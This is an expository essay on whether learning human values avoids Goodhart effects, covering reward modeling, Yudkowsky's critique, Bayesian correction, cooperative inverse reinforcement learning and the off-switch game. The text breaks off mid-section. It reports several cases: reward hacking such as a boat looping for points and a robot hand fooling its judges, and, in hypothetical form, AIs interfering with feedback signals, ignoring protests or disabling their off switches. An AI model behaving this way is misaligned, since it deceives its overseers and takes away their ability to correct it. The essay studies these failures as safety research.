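# Whether learning human values escapes Goodhart effects or only relocates them

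## Goodhart's law and the proposal to learn values instead of writing them down

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone optimizes it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Suppose a regulator requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3 percent, under one exact definition of reserves. Accountants rearrange the balance sheets to satisfy the definition, and the reserve figure becomes a worse guide to whether a bank is sound. This example comes from the essay *Goodhart's Curse*. Its title is a term the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined for what happens when a powerful AI optimizes an imperfect stand-in for human values.

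Goodhart's law matters for AI because engineers build many systems by giving a computer something to maximize, and what they can specify is usually a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what they really want. A Goodhart effect is a gap between the proxy and what it stands for that appears or grows when a system optimizes the proxy. One proposed remedy is value learning, in which designers don't write the goal by hand but have the machine infer what people want from their choices, behavior or judgments and act on the result. Researchers disagree about whether this removes Goodhart effects or moves them into the inferred model of values. The answer depends largely on the kind of Goodhart effect.

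### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a university admits the applicants with the highest exam scores, it gets people who are abler than average but were also luckier than average on the day, so their later work is somewhat worse than their scores would suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, since any inexact measure diverges from the goal at its highest values.

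Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system into conditions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so in the worst storms its readings no longer predict damage as they did. The relation can also fail without any change in the instrument or the weather if the model was too simple from the start. For example, a straight line may fit data from a narrow range where the true relationship curves too slightly to notice. Choosing whatever scores highest on the line then leads outside that range, where the curve is pronounced and the line fits poorly.

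In causal Goodhart, raising the proxy breaks or bypasses whatever tied it to the goal. A teacher who edits the gradebook raises the marks without teaching the students anything. In a less obvious case, a builder who relies on an accurate map of wind speeds can put up so many windmills that they slow the wind and make the map wrong.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

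### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have quantified the regressional kind under the name "optimizer's curse", which is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to have been overestimated. It arises even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it errs upward as often as downward, because picking the highest estimate favors options whose errors happened to be upward. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation in which every option is worth zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of three options is then worth, on average, 0.85 less than its estimate. This gap grows with the number of options, reaching about 2 with thirty.

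In that example the curse costs nothing except a false hope, since all the options were equally good. It does real damage when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse* gives a case with ten options:

| | Five good options | Five bad options |
|---|---|---|
| True value of each | 10 | −20 |
| Standard deviation of the estimation error | 2 | 100 |
| Average of the highest of the five estimates | about 12 | about 96 |

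For a bad option to look better than the best of the good ones, its estimate has to reach about 12, which takes an upward error of about 32. With a standard deviation of 100 that is a small error, and each bad option has roughly a 37 percent chance of making one at least that large. The chance that all five bad options stay below the mark is therefore about 0.627 to the fifth power, a little under 10 percent. So a chooser who takes the highest estimate ends up with a bad option about nine times in ten. The average true value of the pick is about −17. Drawing one of the ten options at random would give −5, so in this case careful estimation followed by picking the winner does worse than a lottery. (A chooser who knew how noisy each estimate was could use Bayes' rule to mark the wild ones down.)

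The damage depends on the noise being concentrated in the bad options. When noise is the same everywhere, the result is much milder, and there is an exact formula for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a true value X and a proxy equal to X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, the true value to expect from an option with proxy score p is

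E[X | proxy = p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from differences in true value. If the true value and the noise both have mean zero and have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a proxy score of 4 predicts a true value of 2 and a score of 10 predicts 5. If the noise has three times the variance of the true value, a score of 4 predicts a true value of only 1.

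In all of these cases, a higher proxy score still means a higher expected true value, so the option with the highest score remains the best choice, even though the gap between score and true value widens as the score rises. Noise of this kind cannot by itself make the outcome worse as optimization continues. If the true objective starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising, as it did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, then either the noise violates the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is present. Gao and colleagues mostly suspect the extremal kind. Every learned model of values contains errors, so it matters how those errors are distributed and whether they are largest among the options that a strong optimizer would pick.

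### A goal written by hand

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward. Traditionally, the designers supply the reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each step earns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is often natural in games, where winning earns a positive reward and losing a negative one, but much harder for language models, whose desired behavior does not reduce easily to a formula.

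A written objective can go wrong even in a game. The usual example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which most people understand to be about finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a good score would go with a good race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

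The optimization succeeded in making the agent very good at what its designers had told it to do. Their mistake was leaving finishing the race out of the reward. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this looks mostly like extremal Goodhart, because points are a fair sign of racing skill among people who are trying to race, and the agent's strategy was very different from anything those people do.

Clark and Amodei listed several remedies, all of which replace at least part of the hand-written goal with evidence from other sources. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. People could rate the agent's attempts, or the agent could infer from many similar games that finishing is usually the goal. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, but they reported no experiment to test this.

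### Fitting a goal to people's choices

Nate Soares discussed the general idea in *The value learning problem*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. In the abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Soares worries that a superintelligent machine will do what its program specifies, which may not be what its makers intended, and asks how to build a system that learns what to value.

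A system that learns only to imitate people can at best match them. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the larger aim of learning a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) that captures what humans care about, so that an AI optimizing it could make the world better for people than they could themselves. Goodhart's law becomes a problem again here because an AI that is to do better than people have done must act in ways people have not, and so must rely on the learned function where there was little or no behavior to learn from.

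Reward modeling is the most widely used version of this proposal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The method first uses a user's feedback to learn a reward function that captures what the user intends, then trains an agent by reinforcement learning to maximize that function.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work with modern neural networks. Its agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots without seeing the true score. From time to time, a person watched two clips of the agent's behavior, each a second or two long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict these choices. Meanwhile, the agent trained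 to maximize the reward the model predicted, which produced new behavior for people to compare. Contractors typically judged a pair in three to five seconds, and an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Let r(A) be the total reward that the network assigns to clip A. The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is then

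P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person picks clip A is 50 percent. A lead of 1 point for A raises it to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If clip A leads by 1 point and the person picks B, the network had given that choice a probability of 27 percent, and the adjustment narrows the lead. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, because human judges make some mistakes no matter how obvious the better clip is.

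Nobody observes the reward directly. The fitting procedure infers a reward that would explain the choices, but the choices do not determine it completely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that only differences in reward affect the predictions, so adding the same amount to every score does not change them.

For language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. Engineers make the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then commonly optimize against it in one of two ways.

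The simpler method is best-of-n. The language model produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model does not change, and a larger n means a more extensive search. This is the same procedure as picking the highest of ten estimates, with the reward model supplying the estimates.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Without a constraint, this training can make the model very different from the original and lead it to produce answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Engineers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the reward, in proportion to the KL divergence between the new model and the original.

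KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, it is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is than it was under the original model. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. A divergence of 1 nat means that the new model's answers are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they used to be, and for 1 bit the factor is 2. Researchers often use KL divergence to express optimization pressure, or how hard a system has optimized its proxy. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 4 answers gives about 0.6 nats, the best of 1,000 about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10. KL divergence is less useful for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n for a similar gain.

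### What learning fixes

The case for learning is strong when a goal is easy to recognize but hard to write down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which covers the same research as Christiano and colleagues' paper, describes teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function that multiplied a measure of backward roll by a weighted sum of terms for height, joint activity and backward slide. The resulting backflip was much less elegant than one learned from about 900 human comparisons, and giving those comparisons took a person less than an hour. The researchers also used human feedback to teach an agent in the driving game Enduro to keep exactly level with the other cars instead of overtaking them, a goal that was not part of the game's score.

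The comparisons convey what the judges take into account without having thought to list it. If a designer forgets to specify that the boat should finish the race, the result is a boat that circles in a lagoon. But a judge who sees a clip of that boat on fire and a clip of another boat racing can tell which is better, even without having foreseen the circling.

More recent work suggests that such omissions can be repaired with little human feedback. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025) kept the faulty hand-written reward and used human preferences to learn a correction to add to it. They argue that a reward function can lead to very bad behavior yet need correcting at only a few of the steps an agent might take. On test problems where agents are known to exploit the written reward, their method did better than learning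 a reward from scratch and needed far fewer preference comparisons, so the hand-written reward evidently held useful information.

All of these repairs depend on the flaw showing up in the evidence and the judge noticing it. In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the human judges as if it had a grip. Their approval was a proxy for a successful grasp, and the robot hand learned to get approval without grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the judges see depth.

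The reward model can also make mistakes that the judges did not. Gao and colleagues describe a model trained on answers among which the longer ones were always better. It may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a system that optimizes it will then produce answers much longer than is useful. They had seen language models do this. Clark and Amodei raised a more general form of the worry in 2016, when they proposed learning as a remedy for the circling boat. They warned that a neural network that infers rewards might have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

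Replacing the game's score with a reward model gives the designer a much better account of what people want, but the agent will still push the model's output as high as it can, so the learned model may be another proxy.

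## The view that a learned model of values is one more proxy

In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky argues that value learning moves Goodhart effects without removing them. In his view, even a model of values that is right on average will rate some outcomes too highly, and a powerful AI that optimizes the model is likely to choose one of those.

### Why optimization finds the errors

Let V stand for people's true values and U for the AI's estimate of them. The optimizer's curse applies even if U is close to V almost everywhere and errs downward as often as upward, because the AI brings about the outcome with the highest U, which is likely to be one that U overrates. Yudkowsky expects the highest-U outcomes to come especially from regions where the learning worked poorly and U is a noisy guide to V, just as the noisy options usually won in his ten-option example.

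A more capable AI makes this worse because it searches more widely. Suppose U overrates one outcome in a million so much that it scores above every good outcome. An AI that considers 100 outcomes at random has about a 0.01 percent chance of finding one. If it considers a million, the chance is 63 percent, and at ten million it is nearly certain. The model of values is the same in all three cases, and it would pass almost any test based on a random sample of outcomes.

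This can happen even if the AI doesn't list its options one by one. Gradient ascent improves a plan through many small changes in whatever direction raises U, including when the increase comes from an error in U. The AI also doesn't have to be looking for loopholes, since a search for high values of U favors overrated outcomes.

Yudkowsky thinks that using Bayes' rule to discount noisy estimates is only a partial remedy. The AI needs to know how noisy the estimates are, and a wide enough search will find options for which it is wrong about the noise.

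He compares the problem to building rockets, where enormous pressures break parts that would hold in ordinary machines. The comparison assumes that small errors are enough to ruin the outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) identifies this assumption as central to the argument that AI is dangerous, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a formal version of it that applies only to sufficiently capable agents.

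### What more evidence can fix

The obvious reply is that the AI should treat U as a provisional estimate and keep improving it. Yudkowsky agrees that this is what anyone would want to do. His objection is that the AI can only improve its estimate of whatever its designers have formally told it to estimate, which he calls T. The designers hope that T is the same as V. OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to hover in front of an object so that it appeared to grasp it, shows how the three can differ:

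| | Meaning | In the robot-hand experiment |
|---|---|---|
| V, true values | What people really want | The hand grasps the object |
| T, formal target | What the designers told the AI to find out | Which clips the judges prefer |
| U, estimate | What the AI currently believes T to be | The reward model's predictions of the judges' choices |

Learning closes the gap between U and T. With more comparisons, the reward model makes fewer mistakes about what the judges prefer, and Yudkowsky accepts that a more advanced AI would gradually eliminate this class of error. But the judges approved of the hovering hand, so more comparisons from the same judges, looking at the same camera image, would only have made the model better at predicting that approval. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which changed what the judges could see and therefore changed T.

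Yudkowsky returns to this point in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. People who rate an AI's behavior make systematic errors, so the model that best predicts their ratings has learned those errors too, and it correctly predicts high ratings for outcomes that fool the raters. More data would average out random errors, but it makes the model reproduce systematic ones more accurately.

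Changing the source of the evidence doesn't avoid this problem. An AI that infers values from behavior needs a theory of how behavior relates to what people want, and that theory is part of T. If the AI treats every purchase as a sign of what the buyer values, it will infer that a smoker who is trying to quit values cigarettes. Even people who choose among AIs by watching their behavior are selecting for what they can observe.

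### The brain scan

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI whose designers define human values by reference to human brains. The definition is slightly wrong and nobody has noticed, but its other details don't matter much.

Early on, the AI knows little about brains, so it is very uncertain about T. What people do and say is useful evidence, because brains produce behavior. If someone warns the AI that killing the housecat would be bad, it takes the warning into account. At this stage it seems to be learning values as its designers hoped.

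Later, the AI is advanced enough to scan a human brain with molecular nanotechnology, and the scan resolves all its uncertainty about T. Under the definition it was given, the best outcome turns out to be feeding people heroin, because that is what human brains want most. People shout at it to stop. Shouting would have changed the AI's estimate when it was uncertain, but now it gives the AI no new information about T, so U doesn't change and the AI carries on.

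The AI reasons correctly throughout. T differed from V from the beginning, but in the early phase the AI's ignorance protected people by making it wary of the outcomes where the two differed. Better learning removed that protection. Tests run in the early phase would therefore have been reassuring and wouldn't have revealed the flaw.

The technology is imaginary, but the example works for any target that the AI can finish learning about. Yudkowsky argues that choosing a target it can never finish learning about doesn't help, because if no evidence can reduce the AI's uncertainty, then people shouting "stop" can't be evidence either, and the AI again has no reason to respond.

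### Definitions all the way up

Yudkowsky claims that every safeguard must take a definite form, and that the form can be wrong. This applies to the safeguard "treat U as an estimate of V". A program can't refer to V directly, so it has to contain some rule for what counts as evidence about V, and an error in that rule is an error in T.

The same problem applies to making the AI cautious, as defenders of the reply from uncertainty propose. Designers could have it avoid any outcome whose value it is uncertain about, in the hope that it will be uncertain wherever U is wrong. Yudkowsky argues that this could fail because the AI may misjudge how uncertain it ought to be, or because it may be rightly certain about T where T is far from V. An AI cautious enough to cover every such case might never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to switch the caution off in situations that seem safe,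 and they would have to define those situations too.

Yudkowsky considers two measures worth researching, though he says neither comes with a guarantee. The first is mild optimization, in which an AI pursues its goal only to a limited degree. It could contain a loophole that lets a great deal of optimization through, but a version that works most of the time could still keep many things from breaking. The second is restricting an AI to plans that resemble ones people have already approved. This requires a definition of resemblance, but it leaves a much smaller space in which to find errors.

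A good enough rule for learning values would end the regress, but Yudkowsky (2017) complained in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* that nobody had proposed a satisfactory one, even in principle. One difficulty is that a rule relying on a signal from people gives the AI a reason to interfere with the signal. Suppose the AI is to pursue one goal if a sensor reads 1 and another if it reads 2. If the first goal is easier to achieve, the AI does better by making the sensor read 1. A button for people to press when something goes wrong has the same weakness, and sometimes they won't notice the problem until it is too late.

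The AI could instead learn the learning rule. Yudkowsky worries that nobody could check the result. A rule like "Something good happened if the humans smiled" might work well in small trials and fail badly later. If the AI had learned such a rule in a form people couldn't read, they would have little reason to trust it.

In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski suggests that value learning may face "the same problem one level up", since nobody knows how to specify a perfect objective for the learning either. He therefore proposes building systems that treat no level as perfect. People could correct the AI's values, its way of learning values, or its way of reinterpreting past corrections, and lessons from one level would carry over to the others. This transfer is essential because people can give explicit feedback on only so many levels. Demski lists what such a system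 should be able to do, but how to combine these abilities is still an open problem.

### When the curse applies

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always end badly, and Yudkowsky concedes that he can't state the exact conditions under which it does. He credits a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant, Manheim's co-author. Suppose true value and the proxy are positively correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to two quantities. As with noise that is the same for every option, the option with the highest score is then still the best choice, and its true value is probably very high, though the score overestimates it.

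In a second case, maximizing the proxy U does terribly by the true value V, but maximizing V still does reasonably well by U. Suppose U is the number of smiles and V is happiness. An AI that maximizes smiles may fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, which contain no happiness. An AI that maximized real happiness among human beings would also produce more smiles than there would otherwise have been, even if only a tiny fraction of the possible number. Yudkowsky's tentative explanation is that U has many peaks. One is at the outcome that is best by V, but the highest is somewhere else, where V is low.

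*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an essay Garrabrant has since replaced with an updated version, shows that a single exception can spoil the favorable case. The first level is regressional Goodhart. At the second, the proxy and the true value are correlated overall but not at the extreme. Suppose the proxy can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, and the true value equals the proxy except at 1,000, where it is 0. The correlation is nearly perfect, but choosing the option with the highest proxy gives a true value of 0.

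He also gives a more realistic version, which uses the same correlated normal distribution but allows only points inside a large circle around the average. The circle could represent a physical limit. If its radius is 5 and both quantities average 0, an outcome with a proxy score of 4 can have a true value of at most 3. At a score of 4.9 the maximum is about 1, and at 5 the true value must be 0. As the search widens, true value first rises with the proxy and then falls back to its average. Almost no ordinary outcomes are near the circle, so this fall would not show up in data from ordinary outcomes.

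The third level is adversarial Goodhart. In Garrabrant's example, an employer rewards a programmer for lines of code, and the programmer writes a script to generate useless ones.

A reader's comment under *Goodhart's Curse* proposes the further condition that the AI must be able to adjust many features of the world. Researchers can often make a neural network misclassify a picture by slightly changing many pixels, and an AI that controls much of its surroundings could cause errors in a learned model of values in the same way. A case with only two correlated quantities has too few features to adjust like this, which may be why it is harmless.

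### A current version of the argument

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a similar position from ordinary facts about machine learning. Training has three sources of error. A network of limited size can't represent every function, the training data are only a sample of the situations the system will meet, and training stops before it has found the best possible settings. Any one of these is enough to make a trained system miss even a perfect objective. A reward model is a trained system, so all three apply to it, on top of the difficulty of capturing human preferences in a mathematical function. Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic here than Yudkowsky, who allows U to converge on T as the AI improves, because they think real training always leaves a gap.

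Maier and colleagues then draw on recent mathematical work on what happens at very high proxy scores. Optimization keeps helping if extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values, but it may become useless or harmful if they are more common. Nobody can tell beforehand which case applies to a general-purpose AI, because that would require a mathematical description of what people want. They regard the harmful case as a plausible default, since the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.

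The claim that some error will remain is well supported, but the claim about the default is much less so. The mathematical results hold for particular families of probability distributions, and it is not known which case applies, so it could be the harmless one. The many unconstrained directions are a reason to worry, but Maier and colleagues do not measure how common the extreme errors are.

They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting the size of models. This conclusion requires further premises, above all that highly optimized agents will tend to resist correction and that losing control of them would be irreversible. Someone could therefore accept all their claims about learned proxies and still prefer a different remedy. The proposal would also be hard to carry out, because they want training to stop a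 safe margin before the breaking point but hold that nobody can locate that point in advance. A very low limit would avoid this problem but sacrifice much of the technology's usefulness.

### Are errors in the rule as harmful as errors in the goal?

The regress argument shows that any method of learning values relies on something that could be wrong, but the error may be more harmful in some places than in others. For example, restaurant reviews are an imperfect proxy for quality, yet people who choose restaurants by them mostly eat well.

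There are reasons to expect fewer errors in a learning rule than in a hand-written goal. Evidence from people can supply what the designers forgot to list, such as the importance of pets, just as the judges could tell a racing boat from a circling one. Yudkowsky argues that human values are complicated, but that the complexity is already in human brains, and the program that learns from them could be much simpler. In 2017 he saw no strong reason to think that the rule must be very complex for limited tasks, such as making a single strawberry with nanotechnology and then stopping. But in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he considers teaching an AI the whole of human values out of reach on a first try, and he includes the learning algorithm in that judgment.

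But an error in the rule for learning values also affects more than an error in a written goal. If a written goal leaves out pets, the harm falls on pets. The faulty definition in the brain-scan example distorts everything the AI concludes about human values and then makes it disregard the people who object.

Whether such an error lasts depends on whether the rule can be applied to itself. A comment under *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* argues that it is harder to be mistaken about broad principles of learning than about particular questions of value, and that good enough principles reveal their own mistakes. According to *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, this requires that the AI remain willing to revise its goals, that it care about what people want when it does so, and that the revisions make progress overall. The AI with the brain scan fails the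 first requirement, because it treats the question as settled once it knows T. If its rule had counted protests as evidence that T itself was wrong, heroin might have been a temporary mistake. Yudkowsky could answer that the designers would then have to define a protest, and that an AI able to prevent or manufacture protests would have a new proxy to exploit. That is a real difficulty, but such a rule would at least no longer fail simply because the AI had learned too much.

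In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant argues that a model of values can safely be slightly wrong everywhere, but is dangerous if it is wildly wrong somewhere. By that standard, a learning rule that gives comfort slightly too much weight relative to adventure might lead to a somewhat duller but still good world. A rule that counts people's approval no matter how the AI obtained it is accurate in most situations, but wildly wrong wherever deceiving people is easier than doing what they want. Reward models trained on human ratings can have this kind of error, as they did when the judges credited the hovering hand with a grasp it never made.

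## The view that an agent uncertain about human values avoids the problem

The AI in Yudkowsky's examples does harm because it acts as if its estimate of human values were correct. Other researchers think this mistake is avoidable. An AI that accounts for how unreliable its estimate is can give lower ratings to options that look good only because there is little evidence about them, and it has a reason to ask people before it acts. On this view, Goodhart effects come mostly from ignoring known uncertainty.

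### Why a correct estimate doesn't disappoint

A standard remedy for the optimizer's curse comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which seems to have introduced the term. The curse affects even people who usually choose well. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper considers three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of estimation error apart. Someone who takes the option with the highest estimate picks the best one 73 percent of the time, but on average still gets 0.54 standard deviations less than the estimate.

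The remedy is to choose the option with the highest posterior mean rather than the highest raw estimate. The chooser starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how good such options tend to be, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with each option's estimate. The posterior mean is the average of the resulting distribution.

In Yudkowsky's example of five good options and five much noisier bad ones, the true values average −5 and have a standard deviation of 15. Suppose the chooser knows this, treats the spread as roughly normal, and also knows how noisy each estimate is. The best-looking option of each kind then fares as follows:

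| | Best-looking good option | Best-looking bad option |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 12 | 96 |
| Standard deviation of its error | 2 | 100 |
| Share of the gap between −5 and the estimate that the chooser believes | 98% | 2% |
| Posterior mean | about 12 | about −3 |

Under this rule, a bad option would need an estimate of about 750 to be chosen, which would require an error of nearly eight standard deviations.

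The general result is an identity. Let U(x) be the posterior mean of the true value V(x), given all the evidence the agent has. If the agent uses that evidence to choose an option x*, then

E[V(x*) | evidence] = U(x*)

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) goes through the proof. The evidence determines the choice, and the average true value of the chosen option given that evidence is, by definition, its posterior mean. Averaged over all the evidence the agent might have seen, the expected disappointment is therefore zero. This holds for any number of options, so searching a million of them causes no more disappointment on average than searching ten. Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean also does at least as well on average as any other rule, because no other rule can pick an option with a higher posterior mean.

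This is consistent with the fact that unbiased estimates lead to disappointment. An unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated measurements of the same option, whereas a posterior mean is right on average over all the cases that produce the same measurement. The second average is the relevant one because the chooser knows the measurement and not the true value.

The identity depends on the prior being right. Suppose that true values and errors have equal variances, so that an estimate of 4 should be cut to 2, but the chooser believes that the variance of true values is three times as large as it is. The chooser will cut the estimate only to 3 and be disappointed by 1 on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that people's priors are generally too wide because they reflect ignorance, so some of the curse usually remains. The chooser also needs a correct model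 of the errors and has to apply it to every option, including the strange ones. Demski, among others, doubts that an AI would meet these conditions. Even when they hold, the identity guarantees only that outcomes will match expectations on average, so a particular result can still be bad.

### Machines that don't know their goal

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building this uncertainty into AI. Under his three principles, a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it should begin uncertain about what they are, and human behavior should be its ultimate source of information about them.

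*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, 2016) turns these ideas into a formal game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the human wants, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. The robot's goal therefore stays fixed while its beliefs about how to achieve it change. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it learns to provide that person with coffee, not to want coffee itself.

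Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals by watching the person act, assuming the person acts as if no robot were there. In the cooperative game, the human has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49, then acting alone the human would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot would take this as a sign that staples matter more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot learns that the human values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth only 1, a loss of 0.02, but the robot's are worth about 4 more.

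In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that demonstrations chosen to teach gave the robot a more accurate estimate of the reward than demonstrations chosen to collect as much reward as possible. Solving such games takes a lot of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced that computation exponentially and relaxed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

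Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that when the teaching stops and the robot has to act alone, its best policy is to maximize the average of the reward functions it still thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. This average is again the posterior mean. The robot optimizes this estimate fully despite its uncertainty, and the result is good if the estimate is a correct posterior mean.

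### The off-switch game

While the robot can still learn from people, uncertainty does change how it behaves. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), shows this in a very simple setting. A robot is considering an action that is worth u to a human, and it doesn't know u. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. On average this is worth E[u].
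- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. A rational human who knows u will let the robot go ahead if u is positive and press the switch if it is negative, so the human gets u or 0, whichever is larger. On average this is worth E[max(u, 0)].

Without the human, the robot can do no better than max(E[u], 0). The value of deferring is therefore

E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

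which is never negative. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the bad case, so the robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. The robot needs no separate rule about obeying people to reach this conclusion, since it is only trying to do well by the human.

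If the robot's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

E[max(u, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the two terms are about 0.35 each and waiting is worth 0.70. Acting at once is worth 0.50, so the value of deferring is about 0.20. It depends heavily on the standard deviation:

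| Standard deviation (mean 0.5) | Chance that the action is harmful | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003% | about 0.000000005 |

At a standard deviation of 0.1, the robot still has a reason to wait, but even a small disadvantage to waiting would outweigh it. If learning removes the uncertainty completely, the robot no longer has that reason.

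Human error can also outweigh the robot's incentive to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting for the human is then worth 6 − 10e, while acting at once is worth 2, so waiting is better as long as e is below 40 percent, the same as the probability that the action is bad. In this simple case, the robot defers exactly when it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it were 95 percent sure that the action was good, it would defer only to someone who was wrong less than 5 percent of the time.

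Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot as uncertain as possible about human values makes it less useful, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In their model, the human does best when the robot is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for general-purpose AI.

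In the off-switch game, the switch is the robot's only source of information about u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if there were others, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn from another source and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an uncertain AI might still not defer, because it might not value learning or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. In the game, the human also knows what the action is worth, which is least realistic for the complicated plans that people would most want to be able to veto.

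### Reading a written goal as evidence

An uncertain agent can also learn from a badly written goal. In *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), the robot treats the written reward as a clue to what the designer wanted, given the setting the designer had in mind. In the main example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so the written reward contains no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

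The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they expect to use them. In the mathematical version, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × average true reward of the behavior it produces in the training setting)

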